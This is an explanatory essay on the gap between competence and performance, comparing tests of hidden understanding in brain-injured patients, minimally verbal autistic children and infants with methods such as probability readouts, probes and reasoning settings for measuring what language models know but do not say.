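# Measuring what a language model understands but does not say: methods from clinics and infant laboratories

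## Why silence is weak evidence of ignorance

We usually judge what people understand from their spoken or written answers. Clinicians and developmental psychologists have long worked with people who cannot give such answers, so they have built tests that infer understanding from pointing, looking times or brain activity. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a related problem because the models answer readily, but their answers can fail to reflect all the information inside them.

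A patient with a severe brain injury may lie with open eyes and do nothing when a doctor asks them to squeeze a hand. The patient may not understand the request, or may understand it but be unable to move. In some of these patients, brain activity follows the command even though the hand does not move, which neurologists call cognitive motor dissociation.

Infants, too, may know things that their behaviour does not show. The psychologist Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), notes that babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about gravity. An observer could conclude that they do not know that unsupported objects fall. Yet infants stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew this all along, and that poor motor control may explain the dropped toys.

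*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in a language model. The researchers asked Google's small model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers, though "Volvo" alone did. Yet a small classifier that the researchers had trained to judge answers from the model's internal states ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

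In each case, the patient, the infant or the model may understand more than they can express. The subject here is understanding; whether any of them consciously experiences anything is a separate question, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, therefore treats linguistic understanding and consciousness as separate topics with different evidence.

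### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced a broader distinction, between competence and performance, in his 1965 book *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*. It covers every kind of gap between an ability and its display. In Firestone's wording, competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and performance is what the system does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", while someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Both people fail, so failure alone does not show whether the knowledge is missing.

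Because talk of "knowledge" may seem to favour humans from the start, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without using the word. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. In their example, one student passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, while another knows the material but fails out of anxiety.

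Researchers can make a failure more informative by removing other explanations for it. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to talk, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English. Psychologists therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone counts this as better evidence of a missing ability than the silence of other chimpanzees, because signing removed the most obvious obstacle. A task demand is anything a test requires beyond the knowledge it is meant to measure, such as speech, attention or a particular answer format. A failure counts against competence only to the extent that researchers have accounted for these demands.

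Correct answers need the same scrutiny. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked which of two people was ahead. They then reworded the lists without changing the answer, for example by writing "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 names, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Even when a model got both versions right, it may not have worked through the chain, because the questions always concerned the two people at the ends of the line, and a single statement about either of them was enough to answer.

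### The parts of a language model

How far the distinction between competence and performance applies to a language model depends on how the model works. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

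A language model turns text into next-token probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list from it, drawing on the surrounding text. These lists are called hidden states, or activations, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the last of them. Training sets the weights, which are the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes. Fine-tuning is further training, so it changes the weights. Prompting only gives the model text to continue and doesn't change the weights, so a different prompt can change what a model shows without changing what training has stored.

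A researcher can thus examine a model at several points. In an example from Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, the researcher gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The researcher can also put the fragment inside a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. Answering this question takes the same knowledge of grammar, but the model must also report on a sentence, which is an additional task demand.

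### Whether a model can fail despite knowing

Millière and Rathkopf argue that research on language models separates performance from ability "almost exclusively" in one direction. Critics ask whether a model that succeeds really has the ability, but they tend to treat a failure as showing that the model lacks it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to humanise machines. They still call it a bias of its own, since psychologists who study humans routinely ask both whether a success reflects real ability and whether a failure hides it.

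A model can fail at something it is able to do for several reasons. The most familiar is the demands of the task. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Limits on computation are another reason, because a model that must answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps. Finally, one mechanism inside a network can interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) can form a general method while answers they memorised earlier still cause errors.

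The linguist Roni Katzir takes the opposite view. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, discusses sentences like "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People stumble over them because working memory runs short, and they often recover with more time. Noise and lack of sleep make the sentences harder, which is also evidence that the problem lies outside grammar. Katzir sees nothing comparable in language models and argues that their behaviour "directly reflects" their competence and that more time does not help them. As an illustration, Katzir asked GPT-3.5 about one such sentence and then told it to think a bit longer. GPT-3.5 failed both times. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, co-written by Katzir, repeat that there is no reason to expect more time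 or memory to change a model's behaviour on such sentences. In a January 2026 lecture, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, Katzir still classed models' errors on them as "competence errors".

This no longer holds as a general claim about models. Telling GPT-3.5 to think longer did not give it more computation; its second reply repeated the refusal and showed no working. Newer models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. When Jiang and Zhai raised it from none to high on GPT-5.4, accuracy on the original ordering questions rose from 77.1% to 99.9%, with the same weights and prompts. Katzir could reply that written reasoning adds text, so the model is in effect responding to a different input. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that weakens that reply, because it repeats an internal computation without writing anything. Given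 a sentence in which home-made lamps needed larger jars because something was "too big", the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

Katzir's narrower point about grammar holds up better, since neither of those tests involved nested sentences. Lampinen's test did, and models that had failed it succeeded once the prompt included a few examples. The examples more likely clarified the task than taught the models something new, since a handful is very little from which to learn nested agreement.

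These points don't excuse every wrong answer. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) agree that the distinction "cuts both ways" and warn that a claim about performance limits needs its own evidence. Otherwise, a researcher can protect any favoured theory by blaming each failure on the test. Showing that the model corrects its answer when given extra reasoning would count as such evidence, but merely asserting that the prompt must have confused it would not.

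Hu and Levy propose treating the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of words as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. In their experiments on six models, all now old, reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave results at least as good as prompting. They conclude that a model's failure under questioning cannot show that it lacks a grammatical rule. The Volvo case suggests that even the probabilities may miss some of a model's competence. The probability of producing "Volvo Buses" was close to zero, and the right ranking appeared only when a classifier read the hidden states. However, such a classifier may supply some of the knowledge it appears to find, a problem that string probabilities do not raise.

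### Counting the errors

A test of understanding can go wrong in two ways. A false positive credits knowledge that is absent, and a false negative misses knowledge that is present. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 unresponsive patients understand speech, and that a test gives these invented results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 80 | 120 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Do not understand | 40 (false positives) | 760 | 800 |
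| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that test negative, here 760 of 800, or 95%. The base rate is the share of true cases in the whole group, here 20%.

Before the test, a patient has a 20% chance of understanding. Passing raises that chance to 67% (80 of the 120 who pass), while failing lowers it only to 14% (120 of the 880 who fail). Failing is weak evidence that a patient doesn't understand, because the test misses so many who do. The same is true of any test on which people who have the knowledge often stay silent.

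The base rate matters as much as the test. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients understood, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct passes and 49 false ones, so a patient who passed would have a 14% chance of understanding. If half of them understood, a patient who failed would still have a 39% chance of understanding. With language models the base rate is often unknown, because nobody has an independent list of what a given model has stored.

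Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how strong the evidence must be before the tester, or the person under test, says yes. This threshold is the criterion. Signal detection theory separates it from the ability to tell cases apart. The theory supposes that every case yields some amount of evidence, and that the amounts form two bell curves, one for cases where the signal is present and one for cases of mere noise. The measure d-prime (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. With H for sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity),

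d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve and c is the criterion. A c of zero marks a threshold midway between the curves, a positive value a strict one and a negative value a lenient one. For the invented test d′ is about 1.4 and c about 0.95, which is strict. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would leave d′ unchanged and bring sensitivity and specificity both to about 76%. Many of the missed patients would then pass, and so would many more who understand nothing.

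A lenient criterion can distort results just as badly. When Jiang and Zhai phrased their ordering questions in terms of left and right, GPT-4.1 said yes to 78% of them, though yes was correct for only half. Its accuracy was 70.9%. If nearly all its answers were valid, these figures imply it got about 99% of the yes questions right but only about 43% of the no questions. That gives a d′ of roughly 2.1, which would yield about 85% accuracy with a neutral criterion. A good part of the model's apparent weakness on these questions therefore came from its readiness to say yes.

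Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a single fact in much the same way, by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and counting how often the correct one scores higher. The Volvo question had two correct answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, fewer than the four expected by chance, while the classifier ranked all eight correctly. Even with a perfect ranking, deciding which answers to accept still requires a threshold. The classifier gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465,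 so a rule that accepted answers above 0.5 would have rejected it.

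## Pointing, yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests

A test does not require speech if it supplies the possible answers and the person only has to choose one. In the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, which Lloyd and Leota Dunn developed in 1959, the examiner says a word and shows a page of four pictures, and the person points to the picture that matches. A child who cannot pronounce "bottle" can still answer correctly, but must attend to the examiner, look over the pictures and understand that pointing counts as an answer.

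A choice also lets people score by luck. Someone who guesses on 20 items with four pictures each will get 5 right on average, and the probability of exactly k correct answers is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(20−k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of 20. Adding up the values from 9 to 20 gives about 4%. A rule that credits some vocabulary to anyone with 9 or more correct answers therefore clears 96% of pure guessers. Its sensitivity depends on how much a person knows. A child who knows 5 of the 20 words and guesses at the rest will reach 9 only 54% of the time.

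With two pictures per item, a guesser would get at least 9 correct about 75% of the time, so the pass mark has to rise. If the mark is 14, 6% of guessers still pass, but the child who knows 5 words now passes only 30% of the time. Fewer pictures make a test easier to take, but each answer gives less information about what the person knows.

### Autistic children who speak little

Some autistic children reach school age with little or no useful speech, and researchers call them minimally verbal. *Comparing methods for assessing receptive language skills in minimally verbal children* (Plesa Skwerer, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) tested 19 minimally verbal participants, aged 5 to 21, in several formats. Eighteen took the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test. Six of them could not establish the starting level that the scoring requires, and five got the lowest possible standard score.

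The researchers also built a touchscreen test. Two photographs appeared, a recorded voice named one, and the participant touched a photograph. The average score over 84 words was 72%, with chance at 50%. Seven participants scored about 90% or more, and six performed at chance.

Of the eleven participants with the lowest Peabody scores, one scored 92% on the touchscreen test, and another made no errors but attempted only the 28 easiest words. Guessing cannot explain either result, so the Peabody had missed words they knew. A third participant scored 75%. All six participants who performed at chance on the touchscreen test were also among the eleven, so it revealed no additional vocabulary in them. The comparison is imperfect because the touchscreen test used different words and participants had seen its pictures in an eye-tracking session at least a week earlier.

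That session used the same pictures and words but recorded only where the participants looked. On average, they spent 59% of the time looking at the matching picture. Eleven of the 18 participants got their best result by touch and only two by gaze, but touch and gaze are scored on different scales. One nine-year-old touched the right picture 98% of the time but looked at it only 66% of the time. People glance around even when they know the answer, so someone who knows nearly all the words can still get a modest gaze score.

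Other studies disagree about whether gaze reveals more than pointing:

- A 2025 preprint, *Hidden Literacy in Minimally Verbal Autistic Individuals Revealed by Eye Gaze*, describes 35 minimally verbal adolescents and adults who heard or read a word and then saw two pictures. By gaze, 83% of them showed that they understood words. When they had to point, the group averaged 57%.
- Arnold and Reed (2024), in *Eye-Gaze Training Does Not Impact Performance on a Nonverbal Test*, found the reverse with 93 pupils in special schools. The pupils recognised more written words by touching them than by looking at them, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations.
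- In *Eye tracking as a measure of receptive vocabulary in children* (2014), autistic children looked longer at the right picture only when earlier tests had already indicated that they knew the word. Other children did so even for words they had seemed not to know.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the participants had to do with their eyes. Arnold and Reed's students selected a word by holding their gaze on it for 800 milliseconds, which takes deliberate control. The 2025 preprint measured where participants looked without requiring them to direct their gaze. Some minimally verbal children may also have trouble with pointing itself. In *Minimally verbal children with autism may ‘see the point’*, several children pointed to the shapes that create an illusory triangle instead of to the triangle's centre, and their gaze did not match their pointing.

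Time limits and test materials can also affect scores. Horvath and Arunachalam (2023), in *Assessing receptive verb knowledge in late talkers and autistic children*, tracked the gaze of children who had begun to talk late and found that they knew as many verbs as their peers but took longer to show it. A short time limit would have made them look less knowledgeable. Muller (2019), in *Alternative Receptive Language Assessment Modalities and Stimuli for Children with ASD*, found that 27 minimally verbal children scored higher when they chose between real objects than when they took a standard picture test.

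### The Token Test

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, and it can affect speech far more than understanding, or the reverse. *The token test* (De Renzi and Vignolo, 1962) introduced a test in which patients respond to commands by touching or moving plastic tokens. The commands grow longer, from "Touch the yellow circle" to "Touch the white large circle and the small green rectangle". A final part adds grammar, as in "after picking up the green rectangle, touch the white circle". The patient needs only a few words for colour, size and shape, so general knowledge is little help.

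The longer commands also test memory. In *Extra-Linguistic Cognitive Functions Involved in the Token Test*, Basagni, Pancani and colleagues (2022) gave a 50-command version to 37 people who had had a stroke in the right half of the brain and did not have aphasia. More than 11 errors counts as a pathological score, which 5% of the general population get, compared with 27% of this group. The test's specificity for aphasia would therefore be about 73% among these patients instead of 95%. Most of the errors came in the last two parts, and patients who could repeat only short lists of digits made more of them. Basagni and colleagues screened for aphasia with a single item on a stroke scale, so a few patients may have had mild language problems, but the link with digit lists still suggests that memory accounts for some of the errors.

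*Perceptual and linguistic factors in the language impairment of developmental dysphasics* (1975) separated memory from grammar more directly. In this experiment, 12 children with a language disorder and 12 others took the Token Test. Both groups did worse as the commands gave them more to remember, but the harder grammar in the final part did not lower their performance further. An examiner who took a low total score as a sign of poor grammar would have misjudged these children.

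### Yes-or-no questions

Patients who cannot point may still be able to nod or blink, so an examiner can ask them yes-or-no questions. The score then depends partly on how readily the patient answers yes. If the correct answer to 16 of 20 questions is yes, a patient who nods at every question will score 80% without understanding any of them.

Examiners usually correct for a bias toward yes by balancing the items, so that yes is right for half of them. A patient who always nods then scores 50%, which is chance. If the items are already unbalanced, the examiner can average the accuracy on questions where yes is right and the accuracy on questions where no is right. This average is called balanced accuracy, and Hu and Levy used it to score language models that judged whether single sentences were good English. A stricter method asks each question in two versions, such as "Is this a cup?" with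 a cup and then with a spoon, and gives credit only when both answers are right. A patient who always nods scores zero, and one who answers at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

Balancing removes the false credit but does not recover the knowledge that a bias hides. Suppose a patient can tell true statements from false ones with a d′ of 2 but has a lenient criterion, c = −1. The patient will say yes to 98% of the true statements and to 50% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 74%. With a neutral criterion the figure would be 84%. If the examiner instead presents a true and a false statement together and asks which is true, the patient can pick whichever has more evidence, and no criterion is needed. The expected accuracy is then

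Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 92%,

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two noisy amounts of evidence varies more than either amount does. The same knowledge thus produces scores of 74%, 84% or 92%, depending on the format and the criterion.

Hu and Levy found this kind of rise in language models. Every model that performed above chance was more accurate when it was given a good and a bad sentence together than when it was asked a yes-or-no question about each one. The change of format alone would be expected to produce some of that improvement.

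### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Hu and Levy also compared direct probabilities with prompting on pairs of whole sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the direct test, the model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the prompted test, they showed the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". The model generally scored higher on the direct test, and the two methods agreed less closely as the task and the wording of the question moved further from predicting the next word.

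Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the extra demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they seem to hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (another name for weights). None had received fine-tuning. Each of four abilities had a less demanding and a more demanding test:

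| Ability | Less demanding | More demanding | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Write the answer | Not reliably |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read the word's probability directly | Read it after a question asking what comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
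| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Yes (p = 0.046) |

In one problem with a tempting answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Larger models strongly favored the tempting answers, so greater size did not improve performance here.

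Hu and Frank also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at ten points during its training. The less demanding tests showed ability earlier. The probability of the right last word soon levelled off at a high value when they read it directly, but kept rising for longer when they asked the model for the word in a question.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern. Hu and Frank measured most of the gaps in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is accuracy. A model that knows nothing about the coat problem still has an even chance of preferring $1.50 to $3, which gives log odds of 0. If it writes the right answer 1% of the time, its log odds on the writing test are −4.6. The gap is then 4.6, and it will shrink as the model learns to write correct answers, even if the easier test revealed no hidden ability.

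This objection does not apply to the other two tasks, because both grammar tests have a chance level of 50% and the last-word test offers no options to guess between. The grammar result is the weakest of the three positive results, since two of the five model families stayed near chance on the grammar question at every size. The last-word results, across models and during training, are therefore the best support for Hu and Frank's account.

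Their largest model, Llama 2 70B, is now old, and the trend in their results suggests that current models lose fewer points when asked about short, simple sentences. Newer models can still lose points because of the format. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered yes too often to Jiang and Zhai's left-and-right questions. Companies often restrict access to the probabilities in such models, so researchers cannot compare them. OpenAI removed this access for one version of GPT-3.5 two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, and Hu and Frank had to leave out closed models.

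### Reading the hidden states as well

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), He, Nie and colleagues added a third method to the comparison, a probe (a small classifier) trained to recognise acceptable sentences from a model's hidden states. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Questioning the models gave the lowest scores, comparing the sentences' probabilities gave higher ones, and the probe gave the highest. On syntax, the probe scored 97% and questioning scored 56.1%, where chance is 50%.

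He and colleagues also compared each model with its chat version, which was trained further to follow instructions. The chat versions answered questions about grammar better, but the probe's scores hardly changed. This fits the idea that the training helped the models report distinctions that their hidden states already carried.

The ranking is less reliable as a measure of how much the models know. The probe learned from many labelled sentences like those in its test, while the models answered the question without any examples. To check whether the probe could succeed by memorising, He and colleagues gave it random numbers in place of the hidden states and lowered its scores wherever it still did well. But random numbers contain no information about the words in a sentence, so this check cannot rule out that the probe learned a simple rule about word forms from the real hidden states. The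 97% shows that the information is available to a trained classifier, but not how much of the judgement the model makes by itself.

### Clues in the answer options

An easier format can also raise scores by giving away part of the answer. In a test with two pictures, a child who hears an unfamiliar word can choose correctly by ruling out the other picture if they know what it shows. Suppose a child knows half of the words. They will be right on the 50% of items where they know the spoken word, the 25% where they know only the other picture, and half of the remaining 25%, for a score of 87.5%. The standard correction for guessing assumes that people guess blindly whenever they do not know the word, so it would credit this child with knowing 75% of the words.

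The same reasoning applies to the participant who did badly on the Peabody but scored 92% by touch. The standard correction estimates that they knew 83% of the words, and allowing for elimination lowers the estimate to about 59%. That is still a substantial vocabulary, so the extra clue explains only some of the improvement.

Arnold and Reed's reading test has a similar weakness. Their pupils scored 0.89 standard deviations higher when they touched the word the researcher said than when they read sentences aloud. But a pupil who hears "garden" may find it on the screen by its first letter without being able to read it. The difference was largest for pupils with poor verbal skills. This may be because they no longer had to speak, but they also had the most to gain from guessing.

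Position and appearance can also affect answers. A child may prefer the picture on the left or the brighter one, and a model may prefer the option numbered 1. Plesa Skwerer and colleagues used every picture as the right answer in one trial and the wrong answer in another, and balanced the sides. Hu and Frank presented each pair of sentences in both orders and averaged the results. A child who always picks the left side, or a model that always picks option 1, then scores 50%. As with yes-or-no questions, this balancing removes the false credit, but the score may still miss some knowledge.

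Comparing the probabilities of answers avoids numbered options, but the answers' lengths then affect the result. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. In the problems with tempting answers, Hu and Frank therefore averaged the log probability over the tokens, which can favor longer answers instead. For example, one answer might have a single token of probability 0.2, and another might have three tokens of probability 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The first has the higher total probability (0.2 against 0.081), but the second has the higher average log probability (−0.84 against −1.61).

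Common words have an advantage too. He and colleagues illustrate tests of meaning with pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture", where the first should be more probable. But "cup" is much more common than "whisk", so a model that has learned what a whisk does could still give the wrong sentence the higher probability. Comparing only the probability of "adds air to a mixture" after each noun would remove most of that advantage.

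Wrong options can also make choosing an answer harder than producing one. For example, a person who would readily say that the capital of Australia is Canberra may hesitate when Sydney is on the list. In a 2024 study by West and colleagues, models generally did better when they produced answers than when they chose between them. Hu and Frank suggest that this may be because the study included wrong options designed to mislead.

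## Looking time and surprise

Babies a few months old cannot point to a picture on request, but they look at some things for longer than others. Psychologists use this to test them without needing a deliberate response. The simplest design is habituation, in which a researcher shows an infant the same thing repeatedly until the infant loses interest. Under a common rule, the infant has habituated once the average length of three looks in a row falls below half that of the first three. The researcher then shows something new. If a baby who is bored with a red ball looks longer at a blue ball than at another red one, the baby can tell the colours apart. If the baby doesn't look longer at the blue ball, the baby may have missed the difference or may not have found it interesting.

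### Violation of expectation

To find out what infants expect, researchers show them two events that are as alike as possible, except that one is impossible. They compare how long the infants look at each.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, habituated infants to a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. They then placed a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped on reaching it. In the impossible event, the screen completed the half-circle as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had seen that movement many times. If they were responding only to novelty, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new to them. The researchers concluded that the infants remembered the box and expected it to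 stop the screen.

In *Addition and subtraction by human infants* (1992), Karen Wynn applied the method to number. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen hid it, and a hand then placed a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if only one doll was there than if there were two. Another group saw two dolls and watched the hand take one away, and these infants looked longer if two dolls remained. A general preference for one doll or for two cannot explain both results, because the two groups looked longer at different numbers of dolls.

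### Looking at a named picture

To test whether infants know a word, a researcher can name one of two pictures and track their gaze. In *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, Bergelson and Swingley (2012) tested 33 infants of that age with pictures of foods and body parts. A parent, who could not see the pictures, said a sentence that named one of them.

Infants like some pictures more than others, so the researchers compared looks at the same picture under two different names. For an apple and a mouth, the score is

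(share of looking at the apple after "apple") − (share of looking at the apple after "mouth").

Suppose an infant looks at the apple 40% of the time after "apple" and 34% after "mouth". The infant prefers the mouth after either word, but the score of 6 percentage points suggests some understanding of the words. Bergelson and Swingley found positive scores on average, even among the youngest infants. The effect was small, so it supports a conclusion about the group more than about any one infant. Kartushina and Mayor (2019) did not find this effect in the planned analyses of *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, but their further analyses suggested that the infants understood words from about eight months.

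### Concepts or perception

These experiments can be read richly, as evidence that infants have concepts such as number or a lasting object, or leanly, as evidence that they respond to what is new, familiar or visually striking. In *Who put the cog in infant cognition?* (1998), Marshall Haith argued for more caution. For example, a fading sensory trace of a hidden object might affect how long an infant looks, even if the infant isn't reasoning about where the object is.

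Infants may look longer at the drawbridge's full half-circle swing because it contains more movement than a shorter swing, which is a simpler explanation than surprise. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999), in *The drawbridge phenomenon*, found that infants preferred the full swing whether or not it was possible. Baillargeon had found no such preference in 1987 when there was no box behind the screen, so the two results conflict.

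Infants' preference for the familiar can also make looking times hard to interpret. Hunter and Ames proposed a model in 1988 in which infants prefer to keep looking at something until they have finished taking it in, and only then turn to novelty. A long look at the full swing could therefore mean that habituation was incomplete. The model also makes it easy to explain a result in either direction after the fact. *ManyBabies 5* describes a large study designed to test the model's predictions.

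Cohen and Marks (2002), in *How infants process addition and subtraction events*, applied this idea to Wynn's dolls. Infants who see one doll before another is added are familiar with one doll, and those who see two before one is removed are familiar with two. In both groups, the familiar outcome is also the wrong one. Cohen and Marks showed infants zero, one, two or three objects at the end, and concluded that the looking times reflected a preference for more objects combined with either arithmetic or familiarity. They then familiarised other infants with one or two objects without adding or removing any, and the results fitted familiarity better than arithmetic.

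Infants seem to look longer at wrong sums, whatever the reason. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, combined 26 samples totaling 550 infants and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, though some selective publication was likely. If the standard deviation is that of the within-infant differences in looking time, about 63% of infants would look longer at the wrong outcome, so a test that classified individual infants this way would make many errors.

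The dispute has since turned to the method as a whole. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method? Not anymore* (2022), Markus Paulus argued that too many things affect looking time for it to serve as a measure of violated expectations. Stahl and Kibbe defended the method in *Great expectations* (2022), partly because infants also behave differently after seeing a violation. In a 2015 experiment by Stahl and Feigenson, 11-month-olds who had seen a ball seem to pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it seem to float tended to drop it. Novelty alone does not easily explain why the infants tested the particular property that had seemed wrong, though it might explain why they handled the ball more. These results are better evidence for the rich reading than looking time alone, but they do not show that every study using the method was sound.

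### The ManyBabies replications

Many infant studies have tested only a few dozen babies. ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together to get larger samples.

One of its projects concerned social evaluation. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants a character who tried to climb a hill while a second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When offered both the helper and the hinderer, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of 32 did. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the result counts against the original 93% but does not rule out a modest preference.

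The ManyBabies version, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, had a much larger sample. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.3% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The journal published a correction to the paper in 2025.

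The result concerns reaching after the hill scene, and other versions of the experiment may work better. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants who saw a scene with a ball did look longer at the helper. The researchers suggest that the ball scene may produce a larger effect and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach.

Another ManyBabies project grew out of the false-belief test, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. Children must say where Maxi will look. The right answer is the blue cupboard, so a child who only reports where the chocolate is will fail. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds passed, while 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did.

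Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) did not require 25-month-olds to speak, and instead recorded where they looked just before a character with a false belief acted. Seventeen of 20 looked first at the place where the character should expect to find the object. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by a team that included two of the original researchers, later tested 160 children of about the same age. Only around half looked at the right place even when they did not need to consider the character's belief, so the test could not show whether these children understood false beliefs.

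ManyBabies 2 therefore began with the simpler distinction between knowing and not knowing. The preprint *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months watched animations of hide-and-seek. The chaser either knew or did not know where the other character had hidden. Adults anticipated that a chaser who knew the hiding place would go there, but did not anticipate this of a chaser who did not know it.

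The toddlers did not show the predicted difference. Zimmer, who worked on the project, explains in a doctoral dissertation that they looked towards the real hiding place in both conditions, and more so when the chaser did not know where it was. The timing of the animations or the demands of the task may have caused this. The toddlers responded to the difference between the conditions, but the results do not establish whether they understood what the chaser knew. In a review of ten years of ManyBabies projects, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of the methods.

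### Surprisal

With a language model, researchers can calculate how unexpected a word is from the next-token probabilities, without watching for a reaction. The usual measure is surprisal,

S(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding text),

in units called bits. A continuation with a probability of 8% has a surprisal of 3.64 bits, and one with a probability of 2% has a surprisal of 5.64 bits. The difference is exactly 2 bits because the second is a quarter as likely, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

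Surprisal avoids several problems of infant research. A model does not get tired or fussy, and each test can start fresh. Researchers can run thousands of items and get nearly the same numbers each time. ManyBabies 4 had to leave out 44% of the infants it tested.

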